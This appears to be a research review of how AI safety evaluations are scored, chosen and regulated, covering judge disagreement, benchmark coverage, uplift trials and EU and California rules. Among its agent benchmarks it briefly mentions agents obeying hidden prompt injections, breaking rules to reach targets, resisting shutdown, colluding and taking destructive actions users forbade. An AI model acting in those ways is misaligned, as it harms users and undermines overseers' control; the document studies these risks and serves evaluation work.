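Model A looks twice as safe as model B under keyword matching, but half as safe under the second rule. This can happen even when both rules score every response correctly, because keyword matching measures how often a model refuses and the second rule measures how often it helps.

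In Zhang's data, two models switched order when the instructions changed. GLM-5 had a harmful rate of 7.9% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 had 5.8% under one set of instructions, but under another the rates were 15.0% for GLM-5 and 16.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Models with very different harmful rates kept their order under all 12 sets.

Scoring errors can also create a difference between two equally safe models. Chouldechova and colleagues express the expected score as

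expected score = (share of harmful answers caught × true rate) + (share of harmless answers wrongly flagged × (1 − true rate))

In their example, both systems give harmful answers 50% of the time, and the judge is right 80% of the time on each. For one system, the judge catches 76% of harmful answers and wrongly flags 16% of harmless ones, giving a score of 46%. For the other, it catches 90% and wrongly flags 30%, giving a score of 60%. A tester who checked only the judge's overall accuracy would not see that its errors cause the gap in scores.

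### Reporting a range instead of one number

Maple, Kumar and Tapwal argued in *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (May 2026) that researchers should report results across all the settings they tested. They ran one family of inputs on Mistral-7B in nine configurations. The best configuration succeeded on 69% of requests and the average was 39.7%, but 88% of requests succeeded under at least one configuration. For another family, tested in 36 configurations, the best succeeded on 81% of requests and the average was 15.9%, but 100% of requests succeeded under at least one.

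A defender facing a persistent attacker needs the combined total, while the average shows whether the headline result is typical. The average depends on which configurations the researcher includes, since adding several useless ones would lower it without making the model any safer. Maple and colleagues therefore want researchers to list every configuration and its result.

They kept the judge fixed, but the same argument applies to scoring, and Zhang suggests reporting the range of scores across several sets of scoring instructions. The tester can reuse the saved answers, so at $3 a pass, 12 sets would cost $36 per model. Computing cost is therefore a poor explanation for reporting only one set, at least on a benchmark of this size.

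### Whether authors choose the flattering method

These experiments show that the scoring method can decide a study's conclusion, so authors could gain by choosing a favourable one. Researchers presenting a new attack benefit from a rule that counts many attempts as successes, while a developer presenting a safe model benefits from one that counts few. Keyword matching would often make the developer's model look less safe.

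The experiments don't show that researchers choose a scoring method for this reason. Keyword matching is also the cheapest and easiest method, which is enough to explain its popularity among researchers with small budgets. In the comparison that Chouldechova and colleagues criticised, the researchers had described their procedure clearly enough for others to find the mismatch, which fits an honest mistake at least as well as a deliberate choice.

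A better test would compare attack and defence papers from the same years, written by teams with similar budgets. An independent group would rescore each paper's saved answers with the same six evaluators and check whether the paper had used the one most favourable to its results. If cost or habit determines the choice, attack and defence papers should use similar evaluators. If authors choose evaluators to improve their results, attack papers should favour those that count more attacks as successful, and defence papers those that count fewer.

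Even that pattern could arise without anyone choosing a method to make the results look better, because striking results may be easier to publish. The group would also need drafts or experiment logs showing which evaluators the authors tried before settling on one.

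## How well the tests fit the harms they are meant to detect

A test can measure the wrong thing even if it is scored without error. A model might refuse every weapons question in a benchmark and still give an attacker useful help of a kind the questions don't cover. If developers choose tests because they fit the threat, we would expect the tests in use to cover the main ways harm happens, and developers to replace those that don't.

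### What 210 safety benchmarks measure

Yu, Engelmann and colleagues reviewed 210 safety benchmarks in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026). They used ideas from safety engineering, which estimates how often complex systems such as aircraft fail and how bad the results would be. They sorted the benchmarks by how much people already knew about the risk. Most (170, or 81%) test predefined risks that researchers understand well, for example with a fixed list of jailbreak prompts. Another 33 search for new versions of a familiar failure, often by having software rewrite the prompts. Five cover problems that are well known in machine learning but rare in safety testing, such as errors on data unlike the training data. Only two can reveal risks that nobody expected.

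Fixed tests are useful for comparing models and catching known faults, but a developer that relies only on published benchmarks has little chance of finding a new kind of failure before its users do.

Most of the benchmarks also don't account for how much harm a failure would do. In 166 of them (79%), the main or only result is a pass-or-fail rate. Only 36 distinguish levels of severity, and only 14 of those justify the levels with earlier research, industry standards or usage policies. On a pass-or-fail benchmark, a model that gives ten rude replies in 1,000 attempts has the same 1% failure rate as one that gives ten working recipes for a poison.

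In 143 benchmarks (68%), the tester sends one message and scores one reply. This suits harms that a single answer can cause, such as providing a dangerous recipe, but not harms that build up over weeks of conversation, such as a chatbot reinforcing a user's delusions.

Yu and colleagues coded the benchmarks by hand and ask readers to treat the counts as rough trends. They also counted each benchmark once, regardless of how widely it is used, so the review is a better guide to which benchmarks researchers build than to which ones developers run.

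### From a refusal rate to a rate of harm

A refusal rate treats all harmful requests as equally common. Yu and colleagues propose weighting it by how often people make each kind of request:

calibrated frequency = (1 − refusal rate) × real-world prevalence

They applied this to Claude 3 Haiku, an older Anthropic model. They took the refusal rates from the AIR 2024 benchmark and the prevalences from WildChat, a collection of about a million real chatbot interactions.

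| Category | Refusal rate | Prevalence | Published result | Result from these inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 0.978 | 0.0005 | 0.00001 | 0.000011 |
| Hate and toxicity | 0.951 | 0.0014 | 0.00007 | 0.000069 |
| Violence and extremism | 0.806 | 0.0079 | 0.0115 | 0.0015 |
| Sexual content | 0.848 | 0.0593 | 0.0012 | 0.0090 |

For self-harm, the model answered 2.2% of requests. Multiplying that rate by the prevalence of such requests gives 0.022 × 0.0005 = 0.000011, or 11 harmful answers per million queries. The published results for violence (0.0115) and sexual content (0.0012) don't follow from the inputs, which give 0.194 × 0.0079 ≈ 0.0015 and 0.152 × 0.0593 ≈ 0.0090. Yu and colleagues seem to have swapped the two prevalences, because 0.194 × 0.0593 ≈ 0.0115 and 0.152 × 0.0079 ≈ 0.0012.

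In the published table, violent content is about ten times as frequent as sexual content, but in the corrected figures, sexual content is about six times as frequent as violent content. The paper's appendix also ranks sexual content higher, so the mistake is probably confined to the table.

Their general point still holds after the correction. Haiku was about seven times as likely to answer a sexual request as a self-harm request, but users would receive about 800 times as many answers to sexual requests. A developer looking only at refusal rates would badly misjudge which failures its users see most.

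However, the formula estimates exposure, not harm. Self-harm comes last in the table, although one bad answer to a suicidal user may matter more than thousands of explicit stories. The formula also assumes that real requests resemble those in the benchmark, and Yu and colleagues acknowledge that WildChat is a biased sample of users. The formula would be seriously misleading for weapons, because hardly anyone asks for help with a pathogen. The estimate would be close to zero, and a developer that used it to set priorities would stop testing for the worst harms.

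Yu and colleagues therefore add severity, so that expected harm is the failure rate times prevalence times the damage per failure. Their worked example estimates the yearly cost of copyright claims for a service that receives about 3.6 million queries:

0.6% failure rate × 1% of queries × 0.2% chance of a claim × 3.6 million queries × $31,591 per claim ≈ $14,000

The estimate of about $10,000 is meant only as an order of magnitude. The $31,591 figure is an average on a logarithmic scale, with awards ranging from $345 to $2.9 million. A few huge awards would make the ordinary average much higher, which would also raise the expected cost. This difficulty is far greater for weapons, where most of the expected harm may come from events that have never happened.

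Weighting by exposure can also make a popular model look dangerous. In a trial benchmark on adolescent mental health, Yu and colleagues estimated that the potential harm from GPT-5.6 Sol in suicide-attempt scenarios was about 14 times that from Claude Sonnet 5, although both models fell below the standard for a good answer in 12.5% of cases. The gap comes from the estimated reach among teenagers, which was 59% for ChatGPT and 3% for Claude. That is a ratio of about 20, so the estimated harm per conversation was, if anything, lower for GPT-5.6 Sol. A regulator deciding where an improvement would protect the most people could use the total, but a parent choosing a chatbot would need the rate per conversation.

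### Ten risks from agents

Agents can do harm through their actions as well as their answers, so tests written for chatbots fit them poorly. In *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, Li, Fung and colleagues (2026) catalogued 45 resources for testing agent safety. Forty are benchmarks of how agents behave, and the other five are related datasets, evaluators and defences. They recorded which of ten risks each benchmark mainly tests. Some have more than one main risk, so the counts for the ten risks add up to 49.

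| Risk | Example | Benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Direct misuse | Carrying out a fraud for a user | 4 |
| Prompt injection | Obeying instructions hidden in a web page | 5 |
| Tool misuse | Sending money to the wrong account | 5 |
| Goal misalignment | Breaking rules to reach a target | 4 |
| Multi-agent risks | Several agents colluding | 9 |
| Memory and state | Acting on a corrupted memory | 7 |
| Environment | Causing physical damage | 3 |
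| Autonomy and control | Resisting shutdown | 6 |
| Privacy | Leaking a user's files | 6 |
| Robustness | Behaving safely only under some wordings | 0 |

Several benchmarks can cover a topic and still miss an important failure. Seven test memory, but none tests whether an agent loses a safety instruction when it summarises a long session to save space. Li and colleagues cite real incidents in which this happened and agents then took destructive actions their users had ruled out. Seven benchmarks touch on robustness, but none focuses on it, although anyone who relies on an agent needs to know whether it will behave consistently over time. The first author alone initially assigned the benchmarks to categories, so other readers might categorise a few differently.

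The settings are also rather artificial. Thirty-four of the 40 benchmarks run agents in simplified sandboxes, and only one uses live systems. This is partly to save time. In one older benchmark, a language model imitates the agent's tools, which takes about 15 minutes, compared with about eight hours for a real sandbox. But 31.2% of the failures it flagged weren't genuine. Simulation is also safer, because an agent that attempts fraud during a test can't harm a real bank.

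Li and colleagues ran 12 models on four of the benchmarks and compared the resulting rankings. Kendall's W, a measure of agreement that equals 1 when all the rankings match, was 0.10. Four random rankings would average 0.25, so there was no sign of agreement. Grok 4.20 was the least safe model on a test of harmful requests and the safest on a test of prompt injection.

A model can be good at refusing criminals and bad at ignoring hidden instructions, so this disagreement doesn't show that the tests are poor. But two of the four benchmarks, AgentDojo and InjecAgent, test the same risk. Prompt injections against Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded every time on AgentDojo and never on InjecAgent. The 100% success rate on AgentDojo may partly reflect a fault in the researchers' set-up, but a developer who reported only one of these results would seriously mislead readers.

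### Safety scores that rise with general ability

A benchmark can also carry a safety label while mostly measuring how capable a model is. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, tested for this using 26 chat models. They combined the models' scores on 12 tests of general ability into a single capability score, which captured about 71% of the variation. They then calculated the correlation between the models' ranking on this score and their ranking on each safety benchmark.

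| Safety benchmark | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|
| ETHICS (recognising moral norms) | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA (avoiding common falsehoods) | 0.81 |
| BBQ, questions with enough context to answer | 0.77 |
| BBQ, questions with ambiguous context | −0.37 |
| MACHIAVELLI (ethical behaviour in text games) | −0.50 |
| Sycophancy (not just agreeing with the user) | −0.67 |

A positive correlation means that more capable models looked safer. TruthfulQA scores correlated more strongly with capability than the tests of general ability did with each other, which was 0.675 on average. TruthfulQA was also the most common safety dataset in leading model releases in mid-2024. A developer could report progress on TruthfulQA by training a larger model, without doing any safety work.

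What BBQ, the second most common test, measures depends on which half a developer reports. The half that gives enough context to answer the questions mainly tests reading comprehension and serves as a comparison for the ambiguous half. Ren and colleagues criticised Google DeepMind for presenting results from the half with enough context as a measure of safety.

A high correlation with capability undermines a claim that safety work caused an improvement, but it doesn't show that the benchmark fails to measure a harm. If more capable models do repeat fewer falsehoods, their users benefit, whatever the cause. Ren and colleagues also caution that a low correlation doesn't make a benchmark good, and a test that produced random scores would have a correlation near zero. For tests of dangerous abilities, testers should expect a strong correlation with capability, since a stronger model may well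 be more useful to an attacker.

The figures are out of date, because the sample included models such as Llama 2 and Mixtral, but the advice has held up better. Li and colleagues recommend that new agent benchmarks report how their scores correlate with capability and compare models at the same level of usefulness, so that an incompetent agent doesn't pass for a safe one. Of the 40 benchmarks they examined, 24 don't measure usefulness. They also note several recent studies in which more capable agents were easier to attack or misbehaved more, so greater capability may often lower an agent's safety score.

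### Biology, from written answers to laboratory work

Someone trying to make a biological weapon would have to learn the science, plan the work, obtain materials, carry out procedures by hand and correct mistakes. A test fits the threat only if it covers the step that would otherwise stop that person.

Readers can compare AI companies' biology tests using the *AI Safety Index* (2025), a report card on the companies from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks. The institute's December 2025 evidence sheet covers eight flagship models.

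| Step | Tests that companies reported in 2025 | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Recalling facts | WMDP, a multiple-choice set (Google, xAI) | Whether a person could use the facts |
| Understanding a written procedure | Parts of LAB-Bench (Anthropic, Google, OpenAI) | Whether a novice would ask the right questions |
| Finding out what went wrong | Virology Capabilities Test (Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI) and OpenAI's TroubleshootingBench | Whether a novice would notice and describe the fault |
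| Obtaining materials | DNA screening test (Anthropic) | Whether the designs would work |
| Planning across several stages | Long written or computer-based tasks (Anthropic, OpenAI) | Whether the plan would survive contact with a laboratory |
| Working by hand | None listed | Everything about manual skill |

Google's quantitative tests for Gemini 2.5 Pro were all multiple-choice, though experts also assessed the model with open-ended questions. xAI used public benchmarks for Grok 4, and its version of the virology test left out the images. Meta said it had run expert-designed tests on Llama 4 but gave no details. The sheet lists no biology tests for DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba. An earlier Future of Life Institute sheet, from July 2025, lists only one uplift trial, Anthropic's study of weapons acquisition for Claude Opus 4.

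By 2025, leading models outperformed experts on written biology questions, so these tests could no longer rule out the danger. A high score also did not show whether a novice could turn the answers into results.

### The trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested the manual step directly. Between June and August 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked alone on five tasks that together resemble the process of producing a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use the internet without AI. The models ran without safety classifiers. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

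The main measure, which the researchers chose in advance, was whether a participant completed the three core tasks within eight weeks. Four of the 77 people with AI access did (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). AI access therefore produced no detectable benefit on this measure.

Other measures looked somewhat better for AI. In the cell culture task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, a difference just short of statistical significance. The AI group also succeeded about six days earlier on this task and was ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. After the trial, Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by 1.4. The 95% range, from 0.74 to 2.62, includes both a modest hindrance and a substantial benefit.

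The trial had little statistical power because few people finished. Hong and colleagues had planned for 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to complete the core tasks. At the completion rate they observed, they had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. By a standard calculation, a trial would need roughly 320 people in each group, more than four times the size of this one, to have an 80% chance of detecting an increase from 6.6% to 13.2%.

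The results also show that testers can easily misjudge which step is the obstacle. The researchers expected cell culture to be hard because people usually learn it from a mentor, yet more than half of the internet group managed it. Molecular cloning was much harder than they expected. The models often gave incorrect sequences and reagents for that task, and the people using them requested the right materials about as often as the internet group.

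Hong and colleagues suggest two reasons why models did so much better in written tests. Experts write the test questions and supply the technical terms, whereas a novice may not know what to ask and may not recognise a wrong answer. The participants may also have used the models poorly. Forty per cent of the AI group never uploaded an image, and both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. But participants who used AI more were not detectably more successful at cell culture, so more practice with chatbots might not have helped much.

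The trial implies that the expert-level scores companies reported on multiple-choice tests in 2025 were poor evidence of how much their models would help a novice in a laboratory. The companies that said their models gave novices little practical help may have been right, but those tests couldn't have shown it.

The trial doesn't show that current models are safe. Its participants mostly used models from mid-2025, and the researchers warn against treating the result as a worst case. The trial also left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, where a model might help more or less than it did with the tasks tested. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, helped fund the trial and advised on its design but had no authority over the design. The researchers registered their main outcome in advance, which limits how much anyone could have influenced the result.

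### Outside gradings of companies' tests

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) graded nine companies on risk assessment. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received a C+, Meta a D+ and xAI a D−. Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. Seven outside experts did the grading, though not every expert graded every subject.

One reviewer criticised an "overly narrow definition of dangerous capabilities" and companies' failure to explain how they choose which risks to test. The index also reports that no company ran an uplift trial on its graded flagship model. Anthropic had reported two such trials for Mythos Preview in April, so this finding applies only to the graded models, not to everything the companies test. It still suggests that uplift trials are rare even among companies that can afford them.

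The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it often can't distinguish poor transparency from poor practice and that it can't verify what companies tell it. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai answered its survey, which gave them a chance to fill gaps in the public record. The other four companies didn't answer, so a low grade for one of them may partly reflect missing information.

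Zach Stein-Perlman, who ran the website AISafetyClaims.org, argued in *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* that developers rarely explain how their results justify their conclusions. For example, OpenAI's o3 matched or beat experts on most of its biology tests. OpenAI still concluded that the model didn't meaningfully help novices, and didn't say which result would have changed that conclusion.

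Stein-Perlman's strongest example was Meta's cyber tests. In CyberSecEval 2, Meta's models got low scores, and Meta concluded that language models in their current state were unlikely to disrupt cyberattack and defence. Other researchers then let models use tools and reason step by step, and the score on one test rose from 5% to 100%. The tasks may have been relevant to the threat, but Meta's version of the test didn't match how real attackers would use models, which would include tools and step-by-step reasoning.

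Meta kept the same method in CyberSecEval 3 and listed the missing tools and reasoning as a limitation. Anthropic gave a fuller explanation for a similar discrepancy. It had scored an older Claude model at 21% on part of a research engineering benchmark on which METR had previously obtained 51%. Anthropic said that the scores were not directly comparable because of differences in infrastructure, which it aimed to reduce. This explanation is plausible, but readers still cannot tell how much ability Anthropic's version of the test missed.

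These criticisms date from 2025, and the site was last updated on 1 September of that year. By then the companies had changed their position on biology. According to *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI all said their strongest models might have dangerous biological capabilities, and they relied on safeguards to prevent misuse.

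### Severe risks and everyday harms

The fit between tests and harms better explains which severe risks companies test for than how they test for them. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) examined safety frameworks from 12 companies, all of which focus on catastrophic risks. Page counts in the July 2025 sheet suggest how much attention these risks receive. Anthropic's card for Claude 4 had 36 pages on severe risks and 10.5 on ordinary safety tests, compared with 16 and 7 in OpenAI's card for o3, 8 and 2 in Google's for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and 1 and 2 in Meta's for Llama 4.

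Companies also seem to have chosen some methods to fit the threat. Anthropic used different biology tests for help to novices and for help to advanced programmes, and OpenAI wrote troubleshooting questions based on real laboratory errors. But if fit decided the method, companies worried about the same threat from novices should have used similar tests. Google relied on multiple-choice questions for its quantitative results, while OpenAI and Anthropic added longer and more practical tasks. Cost, staff expertise and the supply of ready-made benchmarks probably explain much of that difference.

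Companies have a better excuse for avoiding uplift trials than most critics allow, as the trial by Hong and colleagues shows. A company could spend months on a trial with 150 people and still not know whether its model doubles a novice's chances of success. It might reasonably prefer expert red teaming, which is faster and can focus on the hardest steps. That argument is about fit as well as speed, but it doesn't justify substituting a written test for laboratory evidence.

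For everyday harms, how well a test fits the harm explains much less about which methods published work uses. Developers kept reporting TruthfulQA results although the scores closely tracked models' general ability, and most safety benchmarks use single messages and ignore how severe a harm is. Families have sued OpenAI and Google, alleging that chatbots encouraged self-harm. Reviewers for the 2026 index noted that companies with good benchmark scores also faced serious complaints about their products.

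The index itself relies on public benchmarks such as Stanford's HELM Safety for part of its grade on current harms, and the Future of Life Institute describes good scores as a minimum. The institute sells no product, so its use of these benchmarks suggests that availability and ease of comparison matter even without a commercial motive.

Companies' private testing may fit everyday harms better than their published tests do. Benchmark builders working in industry said in interviews that they used conversation logs and user feedback to make real decisions. Everyday harms are also common enough for a company to check whether models with better test scores lead to fewer complaints or dangerous conversations. Nobody can check a bioweapons test that way, so it is harder to blame a lack of evidence for the weak fit of published tests when the harms are everyday ones.

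## Published practice compared with official and expert guidance

Governments and researchers have published much advice on how to test AI models, and since August 2026 the EU has been able to fine developers that break its rules. Developers often depart from this guidance. Sometimes they neglect sound advice, and sometimes the advice is hard to follow.

### What binds developers

The EU's AI Act sets legal duties for developers of the most capable general-purpose models, and a Code of Practice describes one way to meet them. Its part on severe risks, the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, dates from July 2025. The experts who led the drafting assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have to meet these duties. The Code is voluntary, and according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), developers may show compliance with the Act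 in other ways. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, suggested that the safety chapter might still shape expectations outside Europe.

The duties took effect on 2 August 2025 and became enforceable a year later. Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine developers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million. The EU's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026. Mätzler reported in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that developers of models that pose systemic risks received additional questions.

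California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act leaves more to the companies. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), written with a group led by Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment, explains that companies design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, and public bodies check their claims. New York and Illinois have also enacted laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

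In September 2026, California added two laws on AI auditing. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reported that the state must create a register of AI auditors by January 2029, after which only registered auditors may perform covered audits. These audits assess the internal controls a company needs to comply with state law. An auditor could therefore confirm that a company followed its procedures without judging whether a virology quiz was the right test.

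Other guidance has no legal force. The 2023 AI Risk Management Framework from NIST, the US standards agency, advises organisations to measure the most significant risks first and to document any risk they will not or cannot measure. The Frontier Model Forum, the industry body that helped fund the laboratory trial with 153 novices, publishes papers on evaluation practice for developers. Developers following STREAM, the reporting standard for chemical and biological tests, should explain how each test relates to a threat, how they graded the answers, how they elicited the model's ability and which baselines they used.

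### How the EU Code links a risk to a test

Signatories to the Code commit to first writing scenarios in which a risk might materialise. They then gather information that doesn't depend on the model, such as past incidents, scientific literature or expert interviews, and use it to design their tests. Afterwards they estimate how likely and how severe the harm would be. Every signatory must do this for four risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, large-scale cyberattacks and harmful manipulation.

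The Code lets signatories choose their evaluation methods, provided they are "appropriate for the model and the systemic risk". Its examples range from question sets and benchmarks to red teaming and uplift trials. It also requires open-ended testing, which could reveal problems that fixed questions miss.

The scenario also determines how hard testers must try to draw out a model's abilities. Signatories commit to eliciting those abilities at least as well as the relevant attackers could, and to matching the tools and scaffolding that users are likely to have. Meta's early cyber tests gave models no tools, so they would have fallen short of this standard if the scenario involved an attacker with ordinary software.

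Signatories must also bring in qualified outside evaluators unless they search early and can't find any, or the new model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model that has already gone through a full assessment or was on the market before the Code appeared. To use the second exception, a signatory must foresee no materially different risk scenario, and the new model must score no higher than the reference model on lightweight benchmarks of general and dangerous abilities, apart from minor increases that don't materially raise the risk.

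Cheap benchmarks have an official role in deciding when a company can skip more expensive evaluations. Anthropic follows similar reasoning when it omits uplift trials for models that don't advance the frontier of capabilities. This is sensible if benchmark scores track how dangerous a model is, but a saturated benchmark would screen models poorly.

Before release, a signatory must send the AI Office a report on how it ran and scored each relevant test, how it elicited the model's capabilities and how the results compare with human baselines. The report must include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each test. The European Commission also asks signatories to explain their choice of outside evaluator, but its list of what to report about the tests doesn't include the reasons for choosing a method. The AI Office gets the report with only the redactions that national security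 laws require, while the public gets a summarised version where necessary. A company could therefore comply fully and still tell outside readers very little about how it chose its tests.

### What researchers recommend

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed benchmark papers from six leading conferences for signs of construct validity, such as a clear definition, representative questions and a comparison with a more realistic setting. Keyword searches reduced 46,114 papers to 2,189, a language model screened those down to 522, and 29 experts then selected and coded 445.

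Most papers (78.2%) defined what they were measuring, but nearly half of those definitions (47.8%) were of contested concepts. Alignment benchmarks, which made up 8.1% of the sample, often measured concepts such as "harmlessness" that people define in different ways. Fewer than 10% of all benchmarks used complete real-world tasks.

Benchmark builders also reused at least some data from earlier benchmarks in 42.6% of papers, and in 12.3% they took their questions solely from datasets that were easy to obtain. Availability therefore affects both the choice of benchmark and the questions in it, so a company that adopts a new benchmark may be reusing questions from older ones.

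The figures are approximate because two reviewers who coded the same 46 papers agreed only moderately (0.52 on a scale where 1 is perfect). The sample covers benchmarks of all kinds up to 2024, and most are unrelated to safety.

Bean and colleagues make eight recommendations to benchmark authors: define the phenomenon, measure nothing else, choose representative questions, acknowledge the limits of reused data, prepare for test questions leaking into training data, compare models statistically, analyse errors, and justify why the test is valid. They illustrate the advice on representative questions with the AIME mathematics competition. Its problems use numbers that are easy to work with by hand, so a model's score wouldn't predict how it handles larger ones. AIME 2025 was the most cited benchmark in developers' announcements that year.

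Other researchers have published similar advice. In *BetterBench*, Reuel, Hardy and colleagues (2024) assessed 24 benchmarks against 46 good practices and found that most did not report statistical significance and were hard to replicate. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) applies two validity checks to 56 benchmarks, testing whether scores correlate with those on tests of similar properties and whether they stay uncorrelated with those on tests of different properties. TruthfulQA did poorly on the second check because its scores correlated closely with general ability.

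Staufer, Yang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Audit Cards* that evaluators should disclose who they are, what access they had, how they protected the process from interference and who reviewed the work. They found that most existing evaluation reports left out important context, such as conflicts of interest.

Reuel and colleagues built Evaluation Cards from 730 recommendations in 52 papers. Evaluators don't have to fill in every field, and software collects much of the information from existing sources, so the cards are easier to adopt than earlier checklists. But they mostly record already published information. Decisions made before a test, such as pilot runs and commitments to a protocol, belong in separate records. The median benchmark had only 10.7% of the documentation that the cards cover. Even a complete card might not explain why a developer used the benchmark.

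### Guidance and practice on six points

The table compares the main advice with published practice. The last column gives the most likely reason for each gap. Most of these reasons are judgements based on indirect evidence.

| Advice | What the guidance asks | What published work does | Likeliest reason for the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start from a threat model | European Commission: write risk scenarios and estimate severity | 36 of 210 safety benchmarks distinguish levels of severity (Yu and colleagues) | Judging severity takes expertise, and a general test suits more users |
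| Justify the measure | Bean and colleagues: give evidence that the score reflects the property | 53.4% of 445 benchmark papers give some (same study) | Authors can publish without it |
| Elicit full ability | European Commission: match what relevant attackers could do | Anthropic got 21% and METR 51% from one model on part of a benchmark (Stein-Perlman) | Limited engineering time and different infrastructure |
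| Report uncertainty | Bean and colleagues: use statistics to compare models | 16.0% of 445 papers use uncertainty estimates or statistical tests (same study) | Convention, and for agent tests the price of repeats |
| Use independent evaluators | European Commission: give them adequate time, for example at least 20 business days | Nine disclosed periods lasted from three working days to three weeks (miclchen) | Release schedules |
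| Disclose enough to reproduce | Reuel and colleagues: publish settings, prompts and scoring | 96.5% of results lack at least one basic setting (same study) | Habit, and secrecy for hazardous tests |

These figures come from different populations, so the table can show where gaps exist but can't rank them by size. The benchmark papers are mostly academic, the testing periods come from a few companies that disclosed them, and the elicitation row covers a single case.

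The figures from Bean and colleagues are also evidence about peer review, because all 445 papers in their sample appeared at leading conferences. About 207 of them included no evidence of validity, and about 374 included no uncertainty estimates or statistical tests. Some referees may have asked for these things, but evidently didn't require them for acceptance. Stricter referees could probably make both omissions less common.

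Cost doesn't justify leaving out uncertainty altogether. If a model gets 80% on a benchmark of 400 independent questions, the standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 400), or 2 percentage points, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 76% to 84%. Calculating this requires no extra runs. The interval doesn't cover variation between runs or errors by the judge, which can be expensive to measure for agent tasks, but it would still stop readers from treating a one-point difference as meaningful.

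Habit and weak demand from readers explain the absence of basic settings from published work better than secrecy does. A tester already knows the maximum length of an answer, for example, and publishing it would rarely help an attacker or a competitor. Secrecy is a more plausible reason for withholding transcripts from a biology test, which may contain dangerous information.

Poor elicitation is harder to detect from documents. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares eight companies' reports with the Code's requirement. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, it notes flexible token limits in cyber tests and results over five attempts in some weapons tests. Readers can confirm from a sheet like this that a company used a technique, but not that the technique brought out everything the model could do. The gap on the research engineering benchmark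 was found only because two teams had tested the same model and METR's score was higher.

### What changed when the rules took effect

Legal pressure could lead developers to run different tests or just to report more about the tests they already run. The limited evidence so far points more to better reporting than to better methods.

Some documents appeared or improved around the time enforcement began. On 31 July 2026, two days before enforcement started, *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code* (Daws, 2026) covered OpenAI's account of how its existing work matched the Code. Grok 4.6, which Campsie and colleagues considered the first Grok model with extensive documentation, came out in August. The timing suggests that enforcement may have played a part, but California's law had been in force since January, and xAI may have had commercial reasons to publish more.

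Even the reporting of risk assessments has been inconsistent. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reported a complaint by the Midas Project, a watchdog group, that OpenAI had committed to publishing risk assessments, including for loss of control, and had not done so. If companies can get into legal trouble for breaking their own commitments, they have a reason to keep them, but also to make fewer or vaguer ones.

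Testing methods have not obviously improved since EU enforcement began. Anthropic's two uplift trials for Mythos Preview came before enforcement, and its card for Mythos 5.1, published afterward, includes no separate results from an uplift trial. This comparison covers only one company and one method.

The time given to outside testers didn't clearly change when the EU's duties began in August 2025 either. The three disclosed periods for earlier models ran from about one week to three weeks. The six for later models ran from three working days to three weeks, all shorter than the Code's example of 20 business days. The Code describes that example as suitable for most risks, not as a fixed minimum, and some of the models may have qualified for an exemption. All six periods also came before the EU could impose fines, so they are evidence about the effect of a duty without penalties.

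A simple before-and-after comparison has other problems. Companies knew what the Code would probably require while experts were still drafting it, so some may have changed their practices early. Outside researchers can't read the most detailed reports, which go to the AI Office. Models also became much more capable over the same period, which would have forced developers to replace some tests even without a new law.

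A better study would compare developers subject to a rule with similar developers outside it. Suppose that, after a law takes effect, covered developers go from reporting 10 test settings per card to 16, while uncovered developers go from 4 to 9. The increases are six and five, so the law would explain only about one of the six extra settings. Researchers would need to count methods separately from settings, because a company can thoroughly document an unsuitable test.

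### Poor practice or impractical advice

These gaps may exist because developers neglect sound advice. That explanation is convincing where following the advice would take almost no effort, as with reporting basic settings, simple uncertainty ranges and a sentence explaining why a company chose a test. Mitchell and colleagues asked for that sentence in 2018, and a company that writes a system card of more than 200 pages could easily add it.

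Another reading is that the advice underestimates what testing involves. If one outside team had spent 20 business days on each of the seven models Anthropic released between April and September 2026, it would have needed 140 business days, and those six months had about 130. Anthropic could meet the standard by hiring several teams or using the exemption for similar models. The standard still conflicts with a very fast release schedule, although slowing releases may be part of its purpose.

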